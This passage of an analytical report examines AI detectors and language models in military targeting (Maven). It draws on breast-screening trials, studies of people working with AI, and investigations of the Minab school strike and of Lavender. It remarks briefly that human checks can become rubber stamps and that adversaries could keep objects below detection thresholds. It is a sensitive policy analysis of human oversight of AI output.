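| Both search independently | 10,000, then 585 marks | 88 | about 97 |

The total of 97 is based on the assumption that the ten launchers the detector misses are no harder for people to see than the other 90, so people would find seven of them. If people searched first and the detector ran second, they would reach the same total about half an hour sooner, because people would already have reported 67 of the launchers the detector marked. Two people searching separately without a detector would find 93 launchers in 167 hours, so the detector is a better second searcher here than another person and takes far fewer hours.

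The result for checking marks depends heavily on the assumption that analysts accept every correct mark. If they accepted fewer than 82 per cent of the correct marks, they would find fewer than the 74 launchers they find alone. That could happen, because 17 in 20 marks are wrong, and the Israeli analysts in Setter and colleagues' experiment found fewer targets with mostly wrong boxes than with no boxes.

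If an agency has only five hours, checking the marks is clearly better. Analysts would find 90 launchers that way, whereas unaided they could search about 600 tiles and would find four or five.

If there is more time once analysts have checked the marks, they could search all the tiles. A full search takes another 83 hours and adds about seven launchers, or more than 11 hours for each. Analysts could instead search only the 1,493 tiles that scored between 0.2 and 0.5, with no boxes shown. That takes about 12 hours and should find six of the eight launchers in them. The agency would then have 96 launchers after 17 hours, which is nearly as many as two independent searches would find, in a fifth of the time. This works only if the launchers the detector misses are in tiles with middling scores.

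### Why people and detectors miss the same objects

Separate searches keep the detector from influencing the analyst, but snow, netting and blur still make a launcher harder for both to find. People also label the training images, so a detector learns little about launchers that labellers tend to overlook.

If people were only half as likely to find the ten launchers the detector missed as they were to find the others, two independent searches would find about 94 launchers instead of 97. If all ten were under nets that nobody could see through, the 83-hour search would add nothing to the detector's 90.

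Breast screening offers some of the best evidence on related errors, because doctors eventually learn about many of the cancers that screening missed. An interval cancer is one that appears between two rounds of screening. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 women with interval cancers. In 82 cases they saw no sign of cancer even in hindsight, so a second person would probably not have helped. Some of these cancers may have been too small to see or may not have existed yet.

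Better software doesn't necessarily find more interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial program. The newer one gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers the shares were 44.5 and 45.0 per cent, so the new version improved only on cancers that people were already finding. Similarly, an agency that chose a detector for its recall on launchers analysts had already found could end up no better at finding the ones they miss.

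Still, both versions gave their highest score to nearly half the cancers that screening had missed. So software and people don't always fail on the same scans, although a person who looks again at a high-scoring scan may disagree with the software.

### When people and AI beat the better of the two

A person with an AI tool may do better than the person alone but worse than the tool alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people, AI and the two together performed. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A positive g means people and AI together did better.

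| People and AI together, compared with | g |
|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when that was AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, when that was people | 0.46 |

Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on two different tasks. People sorting pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

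*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer review of experiments with generative AI, found much the same. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the results, and the final set had 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few of the experiments measured the AI alone. The review excluded simple classifiers, so the 2024 results are the better guide to detectors.

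These averages are weak evidence against having people check a detector's marks. In most of the decision tasks in the 2024 review, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person usually chose the final answer. With a detector, the software searches for objects and a person then rejects the marks that are wrong. Only three of the 106 experiments divided a task in advance like this, and their small gain could be due to chance. The 2026 review found better results where people and AI divided the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

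The launcher example also has no clear "better of the two", since the detector finds more launchers but people raise fewer false alarms. The reviews are more relevant to deciding what a box contains. If a detector becomes better than analysts at telling a launcher from a crane, their corrections could easily make its output worse. An agency would notice this only if it also measured how often the detector was right when analysts overruled it.

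### What breast screening adds

In breast screening, as in the launcher search, people look through many images for something rare. European programmes commonly have two people read each scan, and they recall the woman for more tests if it looks suspicious. Researchers have tried several ways of dividing this reading between people and AI.

The largest trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. The software sent each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports that screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's 2026 review of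 AI in medical diagnosis, reports that reading work fell by 44 per cent. This is strong evidence that people and software together can do better than two people, but a radiologist still looked at every scan.

In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) followed 10,889 women in Scotland. Routine double reading found cancer in about 1 per cent of them, which is also the share of tiles with a launcher in the example. People read the scans first, and when the software flagged a scan that the readers had cleared, people looked at it again. They reviewed 1,345 such scans, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. About 63 per cent of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. Reviewers dismissed more than half of the cases they rejected because an earlier scan had looked much the same.

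de Vries and colleagues compared 17 arrangements in all, most of them by simulation. Their main one combined these extra reviews with letting the software replace the second reader when it agreed with the first that a scan was clear. It would have found 10.4 per cent more cancers than routine reading with up to 31 per cent less work. But a simulation can't show whether the first reader would become less careful after learning that no second person would look.

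An English study shows how a human check can discard what software finds. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), software replaced the second reader on old scans from two London centres, and pairs of people settled the cases that needed a final decision. This was about as accurate as using two human readers and took an estimated 40 per cent less reading time, even though people had to settle 53 per cent more cases.

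Before those final decisions, the person or the software had flagged 32 per cent of the later interval cancers, while two people had flagged 15 per cent. Afterwards the figures fell to 9 and 6 per cent. People overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. But the software had sometimes been right for the wrong reason. It had pointed to the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases in which experts had marked where the cancer was. It had also flagged many more healthy women, and the human check was meant to overrule those flags.

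A Spanish trial went furthest in removing human readers. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) describes software that cleared low-risk scans without any human reading, while two people read the rest with its help. The trial also put all 31,301 women's scans through ordinary double reading to compare the two methods directly. The AI method cut radiologists' work by 64 per cent and found 15 per cent more cancers, but it recalled 15 per cent more women, exceeding the limit the researchers had set. For chest X-rays, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that software could clear 42 per cent of scans on average, with a sensitivity of about 98 per cent.

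Skipping the low-scoring images can therefore work, even when a miss is serious. But the hospitals had tested the software on the kind of scan it would clear, and they could follow patients to learn what it had missed. An intelligence agency may never learn about a launcher that nobody saw. An army, unlike a tumour, can also adapt to the software. If it learns how to keep its launchers' scores below the threshold, it can hide them in the tiles nobody opens.

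### The speed and staffing claims for Maven

Most public claims about Maven's benefits concern speed, and few of them separate the detector from the rest of the system.

The best-known comparison comes from 18th Airborne Corps exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 Iraq war. Probasco published the comparison in 2024, and CSIS quotes it as the most striking public measure of the platform's productivity. The older cell was widely reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

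Even if the two cells handled targets equally fast, one did so in an exercise and the other in a war, and communications and weapons improved in the two decades between them. The 20 people also relied on detectors and labels that others had made, so the comparison provides little evidence of the total labour involved. The passage that CSIS quotes is good evidence that a small team could run a fast targeting process. It gives no rate of wrong identifications for either cell, so it provides hardly any evidence of how well the team checked the detections.

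The Army also wants the system to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. In May 2025, Vice Admiral Whitworth of NGA described these as "high-quality decisions" to choose or dismiss targets (MeriTalk, 2025). He added that in an exercise, one unit had cut the time from intelligence to attack from hours to minutes. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Looking at one tile for 30 seconds would leave 42 seconds to compare it with an earlier image or ask a colleague.

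Whitworth also claimed that NGA's analysts reviewed 40 per cent more imagery in a year because of computer vision. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports the claim without explaining how NGA measured the increase. "More imagery" could mean that analysts opened more images or that software searched more for them. The figure does not show whether they found a larger share of the objects.

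The increase is also small compared with the gain in the launcher example, where checking marks is 17 times as fast as searching every tile. Perhaps NGA's analysts still did most of their searching by hand, as Pierson complains, or perhaps searching was never the largest part of their day.

CSIS writes that Maven Smart System helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before the platform existed. It does not give the earlier figure or its source. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Harper, which works out at about 340 a day.

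These are counts of strikes, and a detector may have had little to do with many of them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes how intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets that planners turn into a war plan. Many of the first day's targets may therefore have been on file before the war. The number struck also depends on the aircraft and munitions available. A wrongly chosen building counts towards the total just as a missile launcher does, so the total can't show whether faster targeting was also accurate.

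### Should the detector search first by default?

Pierson wants agencies to search with detectors by default and to allow manual scanning only where someone can justify it. People would spend their time on meaning and intent, which Pierson thinks require human work. Pierson argues that there is so much imagery that, without a detector, often nobody would look at it.

The launcher example strongly supports this when time is short, since five hours of checking finds about 20 times as many launchers as five hours of unaided searching. Even with a mediocre detector that found only half the launchers and raised the same number of false alarms, analysts would still find far more than by searching unaided.

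Pierson also says that China continuously tracks ships in the South China Sea and benefits from noticing changes early, even though it doesn't classify every vessel perfectly. Pierson adds that Israel, which has few analysts and faces constant threats, uses detection software for a first pass. These examples show that armed forces find such systems useful, but Pierson gives no error rates for either country and acknowledges controversy over accountability and civilian harm in Israel's case. Ships at sea are also among the easier objects to detect, because they are large and the background is plain.

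Radiology is Pierson's main parallel, and the screening trials partly support it. In Sweden software sorted the scans before people read them, and in Spain it cleared many scans without a human reader. But people read first in the Scottish study, and in London the first reader worked without the software. Hospitals have got good results from several arrangements, so their experience doesn't favour machine-first searching over the others, though it does support testing an arrangement before relying on it.

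A more serious objection is that a default can remain in place after the conditions that justified it have changed. It may make sense to have a detector search first for launchers on bare ground in summer, but not in snow or after the enemy has repainted them. Pierson allows exceptions but would make people justify each manual search. With a new launcher or theatre, it would be safer to require the detector's supporters to produce test results first, because analysts can't prove that a detector is missing launchers without doing the manual search they are asking permission for.

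Analysts might also lose the skill that those exceptions require. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after they had used AI routinely. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall. Regular unaided searches would be a precaution that takes little extra work, and an agency needs some anyway to estimate what the detector misses.

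Defense One argues that Maven produces targets faster than people can verify them, and cites the strike on the school in Minab. Outdated intelligence could have caused that error at any speed, but the general concern is sound. A detector that searches 17 times as fast gives the same analysts more candidates to interpret, and if commanders expect them to keep up, they have to spend less time on each one.

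On balance, Pierson is right about large areas and familiar objects for which an agency has measured the detector's misses. In those cases manual searching mostly wastes time. For new weapons, untested conditions and small sites where one miss would change the conclusion, people should still search first.

### Language models that work on detections

Maven Smart System uses large language models after the detector has finished. According to CSIS, Palantir connects them to the platform's data through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. In one example that Palantir published in March 2026, users could ask questions in ordinary language about detections from an outside AI system. In another, an AI agent took detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. Other tools answer questions about documents that users upload, or let people build their own assistants. These are the vendor's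 own descriptions and demonstrations of what the software is meant to do, and they don't measure how often it is right.

Accounts differ on how close the models come to choosing targets. The Washington Post reported that AI tools were helping to pick targets in Iran. Defense One argues that Claude, the Anthropic model that Maven used, was a sophisticated interface that coordinated other parts of the system and did not recommend targets directly. The difference may matter less than it seems, because a model can influence the choice without recommending anything, for example by leaving a site out of its summary when a commander asks for the ten most important ones.

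An anonymous NGA official told Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the figure, which again measures only speed.

A language model given only the 585 unchecked marks in the example might report a build-up of launchers at a port where the detector had marked 60 cranes as launchers. It could not report the ten launchers missing from the list. Its answer might also sound more certain than the marks, because a sentence such as "launchers are gathering at the port" carries no confidence score. It would be safer to give the model only marks that people have checked, or to include the detector's measured error rates for each place and season. A model that is also given the images may identify some of the cranes, but Lai and colleagues' tests suggest that such models do not yet identify military objects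 reliably.

The model in a system may also be replaced, and any replacement needs its own tests because it may produce a different conclusion from the same detections. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use Claude, and told its vendors to remove the model from their defence work. Anthropic went to court, and CSIS found it unclear which company's model would replace Claude in Maven.

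### Output that nobody reviews

Some detections may already reach users before an analyst has seen them. NGA writes that its AI provides alerts to "systems, collectors and analysts", and that it intends to supply detection models for the armed forces' autonomous systems. Its description of these plans doesn't specify who, if anyone, reviews the output. NGA's programme to modernise analysis follows the principle that machines and analysts should each do what they do best, but that principle doesn't specify which tasks belong to each.

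Whether an unreviewed product is safe depends partly on how common the object is. Suppose an agency wants only a count. It can correct the number of marks for the detector's known errors:

estimated objects = (marks − false-alarm rate × tiles) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the launcher example this gives (585 − 500) ÷ 0.85, or 100, which is the correct number of launchers, even though nobody has checked any marks. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If engineers had measured that rate as 4 per cent instead of the true 5, the estimate would be 215, and with 5.5 per cent it would be 41.

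Suppose a detector with the same error rates counts trucks, and half of the 10,000 tiles hold one. It makes 4,750 marks. Correcting that count with the same two wrong false-alarm rates gives estimates of about 5,060 and 4,970 trucks, close to the true 5,000. An agency could reasonably publish automatic truck counts and check a sample each month, but it should not do the same with launchers.

### What can be delegated now

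Software can already do some kinds of interpretation as well as detection, although people often describe interpretation as work for analysts. A program can compare today's count of trucks at a barracks with last year's, or list every base where the number of open garages has doubled. These tasks have definite answers, so an agency can measure how often the program is right.

Analysts could also delegate identifying a familiar object in good conditions, once tests show that the detector does it as well as they do and that their corrections no longer help. Identifying a rare weapon still needs an analyst, because there are too few pictures to train a good detector or to test one.

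The evidence from medicine gives little reason to assume that broader judgement will always remain a human task. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, barely raised doctors' scores on written cases, from 74 to 76 per cent, although the model alone scored 92 per cent. This is only one trial, and its prepared cases with agreed answers were much easier to diagnose than a patient who leaves out symptoms.

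Judgments about why a missile unit has left its base are harder to test than medical diagnoses, because an agency may never learn the true reason and an adversary may be trying to mislead it. But some past cases have known answers, such as exercises that ended on schedule or units that went on to fight. Researchers could give analysts and language models the detections and reports available at the time, hide what happened next and compare their conclusions. They would have to choose cases that the models could not have read about in training.

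Such a test could show that models are better at some of these judgements, perhaps because they can consider every earlier departure from every base. At present, the public evidence for delegating judgements of intent consists of demonstrations and officials' descriptions. A language model can still usefully suggest explanations an analyst hadn't considered, provided the analyst checks them against reports the model didn't use.

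Pentagon policy also requires people to select all targets, according to Defense One. That rule settles who is responsible for an attack, and an agency could have good reasons to keep it even if software became more accurate. But a person who has 72 seconds and sees only the model's summary can approve a target without being able to judge it.

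## Recording checks and repeating them before a finding is used

The person who acts on a finding is often not the one who checked it. A commander may open a file years after an analyst confirmed that a building was a barracks. By then the analyst may have changed jobs and the soldiers may have moved out. The commander can judge how far to rely on the finding only from what the analyst wrote down.

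### What a record should hold

Suppose an analyst has confirmed one of the 90 marked launchers in the example. A useful record might look like this.

| Entry | Example | Use to a later reader |
|---|---|---|
| Image date | 3 March, 10:40 | Dates the evidence |
| Check date | 4 March | Shows how old the image was when someone checked it |
| Detector | Version 12, threshold 0.5 | Lets engineers trace affected findings if version 12 proves faulty |
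| Score | 0.88; a quarter of similar marks were right in tests | Shows how much depends on the human check |
| Checked by | An analyst who knows this launcher; no second opinion | Identifies whom to ask |
| Checked against | Five bands on the canister; the pad was empty on 10 February | Lets someone else repeat the check |
| Finding | Launcher, about 95% likely | States the conclusion |
| Still uncertain | Could be a decoy; no radar image | Suggests what to look for next |
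| Expires | 6 March | Shows when to check again |

The date an image was taken is easy to confuse with the date it was checked. For example, an analyst might look at a 2019 photograph in 2026 and agree that it shows a barracks. If the database stores only the date of the last review, the finding will look new.

The record should also state which question the analyst answered, because confirming that a tile contains a launcher does not establish who owns the launcher or whether there is a clinic next door. Searches that found nothing should be recorded too, so that later users can tell a tile that was searched and found empty from one that nobody opened.

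Software can fill in the dates, the version, the score and the analyst's name, so the analyst has to add only the comparisons, the doubts and the expiry date. If a check takes 30 seconds and recording it takes ten minutes, busy analysts will probably leave the record blank.

### How long a finding lasts

A finding can be right when the analyst makes it and wrong a few days later. If the chance of a change is the same in every period, then:

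chance that a finding still holds = chance that it was right at first × (1 − chance of change per period)ⁿ

Here n is the number of periods since the image. Suppose the analyst was 95 per cent sure that the image showed a launcher, and launchers of this type have a 20 per cent chance of moving on any given day. The chance that it is still there is 0.95 × 0.8², or 61 per cent, after two days and 49 per cent after three. If the user needs at least an even chance, the finding expires on the third day after the image, so the record above gives 6 March.

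Buildings change much more slowly, but agencies keep records of them for much longer. If 1 per cent of the buildings on a list change use each year and nobody updates it, about 96 of every 1,000 entries will be wrong after ten years, even if all of them were right at first. An agency could estimate the real rate by rechecking a random sample of its old entries.

Some events, such as discovering a fault in the detector or planning an attack on the place, should trigger a new check even if the finding has not expired. An expired finding should stay in the database, marked as unverified, because it is still a good hint about where to look.

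### Directive 203

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for analytic reports in US intelligence agencies. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain how uncertain their judgements are, and consider alternative explanations. Under the directive, a source's quality depends partly on the age of the information and whether it is still current. Analysts can show both by recording an image date and an expiry date.

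The directive ties words for likelihood to ranges of probability. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" 55 to 80 and "very likely" 80 to 95. An analyst who turned the launcher's raw score of 0.88 into "very likely" would be seriously wrong. Only a quarter of such marks were right in tests, so the correct word before the human check was "unlikely". The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the evidence for it. That confidence is different from a detector's confidence score.

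Alternative interpretations belong in the record because they give the next analyst something to look for. If the first analyst wrote "barracks, but could be a school", the next would know to look for a playground.

Gerald McMahon assessed in 2024 whether AI can meet these standards. A detector can meet some better than others. Software can record the origin and date of every image, probably more reliably than a tired analyst. It can express uncertainty properly only in conditions where engineers have compared its scores with the truth. It is weakest at considering alternatives, because a detector with "barracks" but not "school" on its object list can never label a building as a school. A language model could suggest that alternative, but somebody would still have to check its reasons against the image.

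### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, occupied a building that once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence was built to separate the school from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and found an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017.

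In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the US military's official target-development database, which still listed the building as a naval facility. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives this account, drawing on the Los Angeles Times. An Associated Press story in Iron Mountain Daily News (2026) also reports that one analyst had identified the building as a school.

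The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, according to The Decoder. An analyst could therefore properly record a correct finding without it reaching anyone choosing targets.

Two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school during lessons on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had taken the coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still showed the school as part of the base.

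The Pentagon apparently had a last chance to notice the error. Three sources told CNN that its target-development platform had alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays the claim and adds that Central Command did not respond to its request for comment. The sources are anonymous, but their account fits the evidence that the database entry was old.

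American procedure also includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, who once directed Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

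Newer imagery alone might not have prevented the strike. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which dates it to about 2019. By then the fence, the entrances and the play area were already there. Comparing that image with one from 2013 could have revealed them, but an analyst who only confirmed that the building was still standing could have missed them even in a photograph taken the day before the strike.

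Rechecking a long target list is feasible. If comparing two images of a site took ten minutes, 1,000 sites would take 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for 20 people. Getting recent images and following up the doubtful cases would take longer. But the base was a fixed site that had been on file for years, so analysts could have done most of this work before the war.

#### The number of dead

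Reports give different death tolls. In March Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at least 175. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported in May that Iranian officials put the toll above 175. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, Iranian state media counted 168 people, most of them children. The New Arab attributes a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers to the same media, possibly because someone mistook the total for the number of children.

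The Minab prosecutor's final count is the most detailed. Crust News reports it as 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission also counted at least 156. That makes 156 the best available figure, although the Associated Press noted in September that there had been no final accounting.

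#### People, old data or AI

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. These sources said the intelligence and targeting staff had failed to notice the changes at the site or to add the school to the database. Many people had blamed AI at first, but the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and the base was a fixed target chosen in advance.

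By this account, human reviewers would have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer vision software to look for changes between images. It is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Software that compares images might well have flagged the new walls, but nobody has published a test of it on images of this site.

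The Pentagon's investigation found that the strike rested on flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI, according to Crust News's summary of a Bloomberg report from October. This doesn't necessarily contradict Albergotti's sources. People could have left the old entry in the database, and software could then have presented it so conveniently that nobody opened the evidence behind it. But "overreliance" could also mean that someone accepted a target the software had suggested, which would be a more serious failure of the software. Several separate reports describe the outdated entry, so the evidence for it is strong, but the evidence about AI's part is much weaker.

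The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not damaged by a stray missile or an attack on the base next door. This is consistent with an outdated database, since the missiles would have hit the target listed in it. The mission nevertheless judged that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Its report is not legally binding, and the US State Department rejected it.

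#### The unreleased findings

In July, members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Crust News reports that the investigation had been nearly complete for months when advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff in October that the findings would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November. There is no sign that the Pentagon had released them by early December.

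No one had ordered a standard review either. In such a review, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, go through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence after a strike. CNN's sources said the review almost always begins immediately after a strike of this importance, but KEYT reported that it had not begun by early July.

The public therefore still doesn't know who dismissed the warnings, whether one of them concerned this building, or what the software contributed. A complete record would show all three. It would also have helped if, before the strike, an expired entry had blocked the target until a named person checked the entry or wrote down a reason for going ahead. An alert that users can dismiss without explanation is much easier to ignore when they are in a hurry.

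The 2019 note would have been useful only if it had changed the entry that planners used. Agencies can test whether corrections reach the target database, and how long they take, by entering a harmless one in each tool that analysts use.

### A strike in Iraq with no trace of the software

On 2 February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for the strikes. One of the strikes in Iraq killed a student, and Central Command later said it did not know whether it had used AI in that strike.

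This suggests that Central Command either kept no record connecting the strike to any software behind it or could not find one, though it is not evidence that a detector chose the target. Without that record, engineers can't learn whether a detector made a mistake. If they later discover that one version often confuses two kinds of building, they can't list the strikes that relied on it or assure anyone that the others didn't.

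The record of a check needs a reference number that goes into the target file with the finding. The file should list each piece of software and what it did, since "AI" could mean a detector that found a building or a language model that summarised reports about it. If planners used no such software, the file should state that too, because an empty field could mean somebody forgot to fill it in.

Such a file would also help settle what "overreliance on AI" meant at Minab. Investigators could compare what the software displayed with what people opened before approving the target. Without the file, they have to rely on the memories of people who may face blame.

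### Very short checks and Lavender

Lavender, an Israeli system, rated people rather than detecting objects in images, so it provides no evidence about how accurate detectors are. It is relevant here because of what intelligence officers said about the human check on its output.

In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said the Lavender system scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew from an earlier sample that about 10 per cent of the system's identifications were wrong.

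The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous and outsiders can't inspect the system, so the dispute is unresolved.

If the officers' figures are right, the check could hardly have worked. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an error rate of 10 per cent, about 3,700 people would be wrongly marked, and confirming that a target was a man would remove only the women among them. A record of these checks could still show that a human had approved every name.

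The record should include how long the checker spent and what evidence they opened, so that supervisors can distinguish a real check from a formality. Supervisors can also compare the share of findings that checkers reject with the share that tests show to be wrong. If 10 per cent of findings are wrong and checkers reject 1 per cent, the checkers are missing at least nine errors in ten.

The officers also said that the army sometimes bombed a house after the target had left it, because nobody had confirmed in time that the person was still there. Like the launcher's position in the example, the target's location needed another check just before anyone used it, even if it had been checked carefully that morning.

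An agency can work out in advance how many findings its staff can check properly. If a check takes five minutes, 20 people can complete 240 an hour. A commander who wants the Army's 1,000 decisions an hour would need 84 people for the checks alone, or have to accept fewer decisions.
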